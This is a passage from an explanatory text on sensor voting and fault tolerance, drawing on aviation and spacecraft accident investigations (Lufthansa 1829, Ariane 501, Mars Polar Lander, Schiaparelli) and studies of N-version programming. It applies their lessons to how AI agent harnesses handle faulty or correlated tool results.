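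The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The ATSB found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. Disconnecting the autopilot had not protected the aircraft, because the flight control computers that issued the command also operate when a pilot flies by hand.

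The spikes were probably the mislabelled values described earlier, but the ATSB never established what triggered the mislabelling. It judged a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and lacked the evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. The unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006. A restart cleared the fault, so engineers would have had little to find on the ground.

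The two good units did not simply outvote the bad one, because the A330's computers did not use the median for angle of attack as they did for airspeed. When all three angles agreed, the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and sensor 3 served only as a check. If sensor 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the other two, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

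That filter works well against an isolated spike. If the stored angle is 2 degrees and a spike of 50 degrees arrives, the computers keep using 2 degrees for 1.2 seconds, and the spike has ended by the time they return to live readings. But if another spike arrives just as the 1.2 seconds end, the computers can treat it as a real reading, and the aircraft responds as if it were about to stall. The faulty unit sent spikes for two minutes before a pair with this spacing caused the first pitch-down.

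Because its holding time was fixed, the filter could therefore fail when spikes came at certain intervals. The median of the three sensors' values would have stayed correct however the spikes were spaced, because two of the three values were correct at every moment. Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the flight control system in the early 1990s without discovering the problem. According to the ATSB, the development process had not fully considered the possible effects of frequent spikes from one unit.

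The ATSB also concluded that the failure was hazardous rather than catastrophic, and rare enough for that severity rating. The design therefore met the certification limit, unlike MCAS, whose rating was based on a mistaken assumption about how pilots would react.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling a unit with this fault, and later redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, committed to improving the unit's self-tests, but could do little to prevent the fault without knowing its exact cause. The software change was the stronger protection because a flight control computer can reject a false angle even if no one knows why the unit sent it.

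### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, all three angle-of-attack sensors worked normally at takeoff. About eight minutes later, at 19,500 feet and an outside temperature of minus 35°C, sensors 1 and 2 froze at an angle of roughly 4.5 degrees, while sensor 3 continued to work.

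The two readings were correct when the sensors froze and gradually became wrong. As an aircraft gains speed, its wings need a smaller angle of attack to hold it up, so the true angle fell while the readings stayed the same. The angle at which the A321's stall protection starts also falls as Mach number rises. By 8:03:52 this threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees, about 0.3 degrees below the frozen readings.

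The commander had noticed the stall-protection band on his speed display rising unusually fast. At 8:03:52 the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose slightly. This started the stall protection immediately, whereas with the autopilot on it would not have started until the measured angle was one degree above the threshold. The computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

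The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet by the time he levelled off at 27,000 feet, and he had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay there.

The two frozen sensors in effect outvoted the correct one, as is often said, but the computers did not formally reject the correct sensor until 8:04:54, about a minute after the nose began to drop. The A321's flight control computers used only sensors 1 and 2 as long as both were available, so they acted on the frozen pair's readings from the start.

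Sensor 3 mattered only for monitoring. The computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that differed by too much. When two sensors share the same false value, the correct sensor is always twice as far from the average as they are, so it reaches the limit first. For example, if the frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5. The frozen sensors differ from it by 1 degree and the correct one by 2.

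A check for readings that stay constant might have detected the fault. Both sensors gave a constant angle through the rest of the climb, a rapid descent and more than an hour of level flight, which is hard to explain if the vanes are free to move. A monitor for sudden changes, like the one for airspeed on the A330, would not have helped, because the frozen readings never jumped.

The crew's fault display listed a fault in sensor 3, the one that was working, which made the diagnosis harder. The crew exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who suggested looking up the sensor values and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3. The crew tried this, saw no improvement and switched it back on. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, although the aircraft had automatically sent them the values from all three sensors at 8:11.

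At 8:59, on the technicians' advice, the crew switched off unit 2. The flight control computers had already rejected unit 3, so they had only one unit left and changed to alternate law, which switched off the stall protection. The commander no longer had to hold the stick back, and the autopilot worked again. The automation on Air France 447 had handed over control within seconds because the sensors disagreed, but on the Lufthansa flight two sensors agreed on a false value, and it took the crew 55 minutes to force a handover.

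The sensors' manufacturer later examined all three and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. But the aviation safety database SKYbrary lists a manufacturer's design fault as the contributing factor in its entry *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*.

Two angle-of-attack sensors had frozen on a single aircraft before. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan during a test flight, and all seven people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and that water inside two of them froze at altitude. BEA attributed the crash mainly to the pilots' improvised test procedures, so the accident is better evidence that one event can disable two sensors than that voting logic can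 cause a crash.

A month after the Lufthansa flight, Airbus warned operators that if two or three sensors froze at the same angle, even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the aircraft from pitching down. It told crews to switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, made the procedure mandatory the next day. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) then dealt with replacing the sensors. Crews following the emergency procedure do not have to work out which sensors are frozen, because the stall protection switches off when only one unit remains, whether or not that unit's readings are correct.

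## Investigations of spacecraft losses: Ariane 501, Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli

The crew of Lufthansa 1829 eventually disabled the protection that was acting on frozen sensors. A rocket or a Mars lander has no crew, and controllers on Earth are usually too slow or too far away to help, so the software has to handle bad input by itself. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight after its main computer used an error report as flight data. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software recorded the jolt of its unfolding legs as a landing. In 2016 the European lander Schiaparelli shut off its engines 3.7 kilometres above Mars after its software calculated a height below ground level.

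As with the thermometer above the radiator, the sensors worked more or less as designed, and the software misused what it received.

### Ariane 501

Ariane 5 steers by swivelling the nozzles of its engines. Two inertial reference units measure the rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. One unit is active, and the other runs alongside it as a backup. The main computer uses the active unit's data to calculate how far to turn the nozzles. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

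The failure began in a program for aligning the units before launch. The program determines which way is down and which way is north, which is possible only while the rocket stands still. Its results are meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had added this feature for earlier Ariane rockets so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's.

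One value in the alignment program, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed below that limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit.

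The value in the backup unit became too large to convert 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, or about 30 seconds after lift-off. The conversion produced an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The alignment program was scheduled to stop about ten seconds after that.

The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which had already stopped. The active unit's output now included a diagnostic pattern describing its own failure. The main computer treated this pattern as flight data and calculated a large deviation from course that had not occurred. To correct this, it swivelled the nozzles of the two solid-fuel boosters to their extreme position, followed slightly later by the main engine's nozzle. The rocket veered until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees.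 At about 39 seconds, aerodynamic forces began to tear the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay to the programme.

The main computer did not check message types. An orientation and a diagnostic report can occupy the same number of bits, so a receiver needs a reliable label to tell them apart. Carmakers put identifiers and counters in safety-critical messages partly for this reason. A program that extracts numbers from text for an AI agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the program takes the first number in a hotel service's reply as the price of a room. If the service replies "Error 503, try again later", the model receives a price of 503 dollars, with no indication that the request failed.

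The board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped, because the main computer then had no correct orientation data. A type check alone would not have saved the rocket, which also needed a way to keep the units running.

The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

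In full simulations of the Ariane 501 flight, engineers replaced the inertial units with software that imitated them. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure.

More broadly, the board criticized Ariane's engineers for designing only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks, it makes sense to shut down the unit and switch to the backup, because a second chip is unlikely to break at the same time. But two copies of a program that receive the same input will fail together, and experiments have found shared failures even among programs written by separate teams. The shutdown rule therefore switched off two units with working hardware. The board said that engineers on the project had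 assumed software was correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it was faulty until shown to be correct.

The board also recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort" data. The units could have kept estimating the rocket's orientation, since the error arose in a calculation that the flight no longer needed. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency said it would stop the alignment program after lift-off, remove the processor shutdown and review how the rocket handled double failures.

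### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It was not designed to transmit during the descent, so investigators had no flight data from the period when it failed. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, nevertheless expressed little doubt in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (JPL, 2000) that the probable cause was early shutdown of the descent engines. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), also listed six other plausible causes, including an unsurvivable landing site and a heat shield damaged by a tiny meteoroid. The evidence for early shutdown comes from analysis of the software and tests of landing legs on Earth.

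Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if the same sensor gave two positive readings in a row. Readings from any one leg were enough, because a tilted lander might land on one leg first. The software was not supposed to use the readings until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres.

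But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the movement could briefly set off the sensors. In many tests the false signals lasted, on average, between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Signals of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, those shorter than 10 milliseconds never did, and for those in between it depended on when the signal began. The most realistic tests used a similar lander, intended for launch in 2001, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Engineers unfolded its three legs twice, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or longer. Casani called it almost certain that at least one of Mars Polar Lander's sensors had done the same.

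Once the software had recorded a touchdown, it never erased the record. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it checked each sensor and would mark as failed, and ignore, any that was giving positive readings at that moment. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed. The software's three conditions for stopping the engines were now met: a sensor that had passed the test, permission to act and a recorded touchdown. The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second, and without thrust it would have hit the ground at about 22, compared with a planned landing speed of 2.4.

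Engineers had confirmed that the sensor test worked for a switch stuck in the "on" position. It missed a brief false signal because it checked the sensor's current reading, while the engine command relied on an earlier one.

The software did not adequately check how long a touchdown signal lasted or when it occurred. It already required a signal to persist for two readings. Requiring five would have excluded a 33-millisecond signal, which can cover four, but five readings after a real touchdown could take up to 50 milliseconds, the entire time allowed for stopping the engines. Timing was the better test, because a signal from before the lander reached 40 metres could not be a real touchdown. One line added to the software for the 2001 lander fixed the problem by clearing the stored result before each new check.

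An AI agent might run into the same problem with a hosting service that briefly reports a new web server as "running" while it starts up. If the harness stores that status and the server then crashes, the agent could delete the old server several minutes later because the record still shows a working replacement. Checking the status again just before the deletion would reveal the crash. Waiting for the status to stay the same for a minute would also help, and a minute's delay usually does little harm here, unlike during a Mars landing.

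The lander's engineers had known about the false signals. A requirement for the whole spacecraft prohibited use of the touchdown data above 12 metres, later changed to 40, but it did not mention brief false signals, and the software requirements omitted this rule. The programmers started reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload steady, which was sensible because sudden demands on the processor had caused trouble on other missions.

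Two tests could have revealed the mistake. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but when engineers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and nobody mentioned the signals. A year later, the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the software received no signals from them. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again.

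An engineer finally found the error while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engine shutdown command came anyway.

### Schiaparelli

ESA built Schiaparelli to test a landing on Mars ahead of a larger mission. It entered the atmosphere on 19 October 2016 and transmitted data during its descent, which gave investigators a much better record than they had for Mars Polar Lander. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a public version of the inquiry's report, describes the sequence of events.

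Schiaparelli's gyroscopes measured how fast the craft was turning. The software integrated these rates, adding up the turning over time, to calculate which way the craft was pointing. A craft that turns at 10 degrees per second for three seconds, for example, has turned 30 degrees. Even a brief error in the rate stays in the total until something corrects it.

The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander swung back and forth about two and a half times per second, and briefly turned faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure. The unit set a flag to show that the reading was saturated, or stuck at the top of its range. While the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning at the maximum rate in one direction. By the time the flag cleared, the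 calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The project's engineers believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured its duration when the unit was delivered. According to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), the saturation lasted about one second. If the 165-degree error built up evenly over that second, 15 milliseconds would have produced only about 2.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag.

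The wrong orientation had no serious effect until the radar came on, nearly a minute after the parachute opened. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beams, and the software used the lander's orientation to convert that distance into a height. Roughly, the height is the distance multiplied by the cosine of the tilt. If the lander hangs straight down, the cosine is 1 and the height equals the distance. At the wrong tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres gives a height of −3.9 kilometres.

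The software had a consistency check, which compared the changes in speed and height from the radar with those from the inertial unit. Its designers had considered only radar errors, but in this case the radar was correct and the orientation estimate was wrong. They had also reasoned that landing without the radar was impossible, so they designed the software to accept the radar data once the check had failed for five seconds. The check failed for longer than that, and the software continued to combine the radar data with the wrong orientation estimate.

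Because the estimated height was below the threshold for the final stage of the descent, the software released the parachute and started the thrusters. It was programmed to stop them when the lander's total energy, calculated from its height and vertical speed, dropped below a set value. Near the ground, low total energy means that a lander is moving slowly enough to stop thrusting. But the estimated height of −3.7 kilometres made the potential energy so negative that even a fall at 160 metres per second would not have offset it. The thrusters shut off after three seconds, the minimum that the control logic allowed, whereas ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned firing time as 30 seconds. Schiaparelli then fell from an altitude of 3.7 kilometres for about 34 seconds, switching on its surface instruments on the way down, and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres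 per second.

Schiaparelli's software had no check on whether its calculated values were physically possible. A lander cannot be underground, and its height cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative number in one second. The radar echoes were also evidence against the calculated orientation, because an upside-down lander's radar would have pointed at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen recommended checks on orientation, negative heights and sudden changes in height.

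Rejecting the negative height would only have been the start of a recovery, because the lander still needed a way to determine which way was up. The investigators thought that the radar could have supplied much of that information and that a landing might still have been possible with the equipment on board, but nobody had designed a fallback mode to attempt one. Money was short throughout the project, and ESA had switched partway through from duplicated electronics to a single set. The report criticises the designers for treating the lack of backup hardware as a reason not to plan for recovery in software.

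A capped search result is a similar hazard for an AI agent. Suppose a warehouse database returns at most 1,000 delivery records, with a flag showing that more exist, and each delivery contained one item. An agent that ignores the flag and subtracts 1,400 sales gets a stock of minus 400 items and may order goods that are already on the shelves. A rule that stock cannot be negative would stop the order, but it would not detect the error if there had been only 900 sales, because a stock of 100 is possible. Checking the flag would reveal the missing records in both cases.

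### Limits of accident reports as evidence

The cause of the Ariane 501 loss is more firmly established than that of the Mars Polar Lander loss. The Ariane board had flight data, the memory contents of both recovered units, and simulations that reproduced the failure from the rocket's actual trajectory. For Mars Polar Lander, tests show that the software would very likely have stopped the engines at 40 metres, but the lander may already have failed before it got there.

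None of these investigations provides a failure rate, because boards investigate losses and rarely the flights on which the same weakness did no harm or a check prevented an accident. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if the flag on Schiaparelli had lasted 15 milliseconds, the other root causes would probably never have come to light. Similarly, investigators of Mars Polar Lander found a separate error that could have prevented a switch to the backup radio receiver, but only because they were trying to explain the lander's silence.

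Even a complete count of earlier flights would have made the software that destroyed Ariane 5 on its first flight seem safe. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the same type of inertial unit had never failed in this way on Ariane 4. That good record depended on Ariane 4's trajectory.

Hindsight also makes a missing check look more obvious than it was. Before Mars Polar Lander arrived, more than 50 senior specialists at JPL reviewed the ways the landing could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, gave them a description of the software and its testing that wrongly left them with no concerns about such a signal.

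Recommendations made after one accident can also be risky to apply elsewhere. The Ariane board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates. Schiaparelli's software similarly replaced a saturated reading with the maximum rate and continued, and that estimate led to the crash. The Ariane recommendation is still reasonable, but estimates need to be labelled as estimates, and the receiving software needs a safe way to use them.

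Experts may also agree on what happened but disagree about the cause. The Ariane board blamed errors in the specification and design of the inertial units' software. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, relied on the board's account of the failure but argued that the real mistakes came earlier, when engineers failed to define everything that Ariane 5's computers would have to handle. The two positions overlap, since the board also criticised the specification for omitting Ariane 5's trajectory, but they lead to different remedies. The board called for software reviews and more realistic tests, while Le Lann wanted engineers to prove that the design of the whole computing system met its requirements before it was built.

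## Theory of sensor voting and its dependence on independent errors

Ariane 501's backup inertial unit shut down at almost the same moment as the active one because both ran the same software. Probability theory shows how much extra sensors help when their errors are independent, and how much of that benefit is lost when even a few errors have a common cause.

### One, two and three sensors

A second sensor lets a computer detect a fault, and a third lets it keep working despite one, which engineers call *masking* the fault.

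A designer with two sensors has to decide what the computer does when they disagree. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) compares several options for MCAS, including acting when either sensor reads above the threshold and acting only when both do. Suppose each sensor has a 0.001 chance of being faulty, and a faulty sensor reads above the threshold half the time. With a single sensor, MCAS would activate falsely on about 500 of every million occasions when it should stay off, and fail to activate on about 500 of every million when it should act. Requiring both readings to be high cuts the false activations to one in four million but doubles the misses to about 1,000 per million. Acting when either reading is high has the opposite effect, with misses falling to one in four million and false activations doubling.

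At the same fault rate, the redesigned MCAS would switch itself off because of a sensor disagreement on about 2,000 occasions per million, twice as often as a single sensor fails. That is acceptable for MCAS, but a function the aircraft cannot do without needs a third sensor.

Let p be the chance that a sensor is wrong at a given moment. Two-of-three voting fails if two or three sensors are wrong together, and if their errors are independent the chance of that is

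3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The factor of 3 comes from the three possible pairs of sensors. For p = 0.001, the result is about 3 failures per million, compared with 1,000 for one sensor. Taking the median does slightly better, because if one sensor reads too high and another too low, the correct reading is still in the middle.

Voting increases the error rate if each source is wrong more than half the time. If each source is wrong with probability p = 0.6 and errors are independent, at least two of three sources are wrong about 65% of the time.

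### What a common cause does to the numbers

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's errors come from something that makes all three sensors wrong in the same way, such as ice or a shared software bug. Each sensor is still wrong 1,000 times per million, but 50 of those errors now affect all three sensors, and voting cannot correct any of them. The remaining errors are independent and add nearly 3 failures per million, for a total of about 53.

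The table gives failures per million for sensors that are each wrong 1,000 times per million.

| Sensors | All errors independent | 1% share a cause | 5% share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 |

With independent errors, going from three sensors to five makes failures about 300 times rarer. But if 5% of errors share a cause, the two extra sensors barely reduce failures. Voting can then make failures at most 20 times rarer, however many sensors there are. A designer would do better to look for the shared cause, since cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% in a three-sensor system prevents far more failures than adding two sensors would.

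The calculation assumes that a shared cause affects every sensor. A shared cause that affects only two of three sensors can still defeat the vote, as on Lufthansa 1829, where two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one.

### When different computers receive different readings

Aircraft often have several computers that must act together, and a faulty sensor may send them different values. Suppose each computer takes the median of three sensor readings and should act if the temperature is above 5 degrees. The two good sensors read 4 and 6, but the faulty one sends 10 to computer A and 0 to computer B. A's median is 6, so it acts, while B's is 4, so it does nothing. Both medians are reasonable estimates, but the computers fail to act together.

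In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this difficulty through a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some are traitors. They proved that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat, Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander gave conflicting orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying, because he would receive the same messages either way. He has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey whatever order he receives, so a treacherous commander can send one to attack and the other to retreat.

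Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each acts on the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they accurately exchange what they received, end up with the same three values and make the same decision.

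In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and his co-authors showed that settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, does not lower this number. Unforgeable signed messages remove the limit, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order.

A majority vote among 2f + 1 sources is enough to tolerate f faulty ones when a single computer collects the readings and makes the decision, or when all the computers are certain to have the same values. The f + 1 working sources outnumber the faulty ones. Most AI agents meet the first condition, since one harness receives all the tool results.

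Several agents working on one job may get different readings from the same faulty tool. Suppose one agent books flights for a trip, another books the hotel, and a faulty calendar tool gives them different dates. The harness could look up the date once and give it to both agents. Their bookings would then match, but both would be wrong if the calendar returned the wrong date. The method in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" has the same limit. If the commander is a traitor, it ensures that the loyal lieutenants agree on an order, but not that the order is a good one.

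### Independently written programs

Identical copies of a program have identical bugs, so some engineers had separate teams write different programs for the same job. The programs run side by side and vote on the output. This is *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in 1978. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention two early systems that each used a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected if its two programs disagreed for too long. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' outputs differed.

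The case for N-version programming rested on the belief that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

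The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If the 21 imperfect programs had each failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together anywhere in the million tests would have been roughly 1 in 50,000.

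Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested one hypothesis about the method, that the versions fail independently. Their original conclusion was fairly mild: engineers should use the method with care and allow for shared errors when estimating its reliability.

Eckhardt and Lee explained that programmers who never speak to each other can make the same mistakes because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, or 1,000 per million. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input per million. Instead, they fail together on 1% of the hard inputs (10% of 10%), or 100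 inputs per million. The students' questionnaire answers fit this explanation, because the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

Voting can still be worthwhile in this example. Three such programs would produce a wrong majority on about 280 inputs per million, nearly a hundred times more than if their failures were independent, but far fewer than the 1,000 on which one program fails. Hatton replied to critics of N-version programming that several versions can be useful even if their failures overlap. The practical alternative is to spend the same money improving one program, so the comparison also depends on what extra versions cost.

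### Programs written by language models

Extra versions of a program have become much cheaper to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with the idea again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on one million random inputs.

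Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the agent software did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent software and each failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

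Ron and colleagues simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Average failures fell from 387 per million inputs for one program to 131 for a group of three. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of all failures. Without that program, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting is good at suppressing the errors of one bad program, but it did little about the shared mistakes. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 inputs, the most for any group.

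In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 coding-contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed the same additional tests. About 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

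A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a group of three 90%, and a group of five 91%. Voting produced only 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have given for groups of three, and 44% for groups of five. When all three programs came from one model, it produced 27%. Using different prompts, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

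The strongest model alone reached 98%, while no pair of models exceeded 97% by voting. Ron and colleagues had a similar result, since none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. Voting is most useful to someone who does not know which model is best for the task. Nogueira's team did not test the largest models, and stronger models had less overlap with others, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer systems. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

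### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, proposes voting as a way to make AI agents dependable enough for business. The system divides a job into small steps, runs each step five times on several language models and takes the most common answer. If the answers are too divided, it adds more runs, up to 13. According to the paper, the system meets the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million with models that are individually wrong 5% of the time.

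According to an appendix, the defect rates come from the formula for independent errors, so they are predictions, not counts of mistakes in the three business uses the paper describes. For 13 runs, the formula gives about 1 defect per million, not 3.4. This discrepancy is harmless, but the assumption that errors are independent is a serious problem.

Patel and colleagues justify assuming independent errors by giving each run a different random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. A new seed can help with mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, such as adding up a column incorrectly, but not if the model has learned something false or consistently misreads a certain kind of contract.

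The paper also gives a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families, and a formula for the effect of correlation that works like the common-cause calculation above. With a correlation of 0.08, the formula gives a shared error rate of 8% of 5%, or 4,000 defects per million. That is far below the 50,000 for one small model, but still 40% of the 10,000 that the paper gives for a single larger one. By the paper's own theorem, the method can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005 with 13 runs. The paper gives the limit as 0.99 because of an algebra mistake.

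A more basic difficulty for an AI agent that relies on tools is that every run may receive the same faulty data. In one of the paper's examples, the system checks a vendor's invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract. Suppose the document service returned last year's contract. Every run would compare the invoice with the wrong rates, and a careful model would be as likely to reach the wrong answer as a careless one. The system adds runs only when the answers disagree, so it would not add any here. The paper acknowledges that voting cannot correct errors that all the models share, but its headline figure leaves them out.

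### Tracing shared sources

To protect against a false tool result, an agent needs an independent second source for the fact, and a different tool may not provide one. Two search tools that use the same index will both miss a page that the index lacks. If two stock-price services read from the same database, the second protects against bugs in the first one's code but not against a wrong price in the database. Calling the same tool again offers even less protection, since it helps only if the fault was temporary.

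A developer can look for shared sources by tracing each result back to its origin. For example, when an agent checks two pharmacy websites for medicine recalls, the developer can ask where each site gets its list, then where that supplier gets it, until the two paths meet or end in separate observations. If both sites copy the regulator's list every night, a failed update could leave both without a new recall. Checking the regulator's own notices would protect against a failed copy, but not against a mistake by the regulator.

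The agent itself can also introduce an error that affects both sources. If the model searches two unrelated databases for the wrong company, it will get two consistent answers about that company. The query is a shared cause of error, much as a misread specification was for the students in 1986. A harness that converts both results with the same faulty code is also a shared cause.

Suppliers do not always disclose where their data comes from, but a developer can sometimes infer it from the results. Two services probably share a source if they have the same spelling mistake, the same odd rounding or the same out-of-date figure, or if they tend to go down at the same time. A developer who controls a test copy of one source can check more directly by changing a record in it and seeing which tools return the new value.

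The overlap measure that Nogueira and colleagues used for programs would also work for tools. A developer asks both tools a set of questions with known answers and counts the errors. If tool A gets 20 of 200 questions wrong and tool B gets 10 wrong, chance alone would produce about one shared error (20 × 10 ÷ 200). Eight shared errors would be strong evidence that the tools do not fail independently. They might have a common source, or some questions might be hard for both. Comparing the wrong answers helps separate these explanations, because tools with a common source will often give the same wrong answer. This test can easily miss a rare fault, such as a database that fails once a year, so it cannot replace tracing.

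Once the developer knows the origins, the harness can count votes by origin instead of by tool. Suppose four websites list a company as having 1,200 employees, all quoting the same press release, and a fifth lists 900, citing the annual accounts. The vote is four to one by website but tied at one to one by origin, so the agent needs other evidence to decide which figure is right.

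## Theory of checking a reading against a model

Voting needs several sources for the same quantity, and those sources often share a flaw. A computer can instead check a reading against a value calculated from other kinds of measurement. On Lion Air 610, for example, the aircraft's pitch and climb rate implied an angle of attack near zero, while the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. Engineers call this *analytical redundancy* because the second value is calculated rather than measured by a duplicate sensor.

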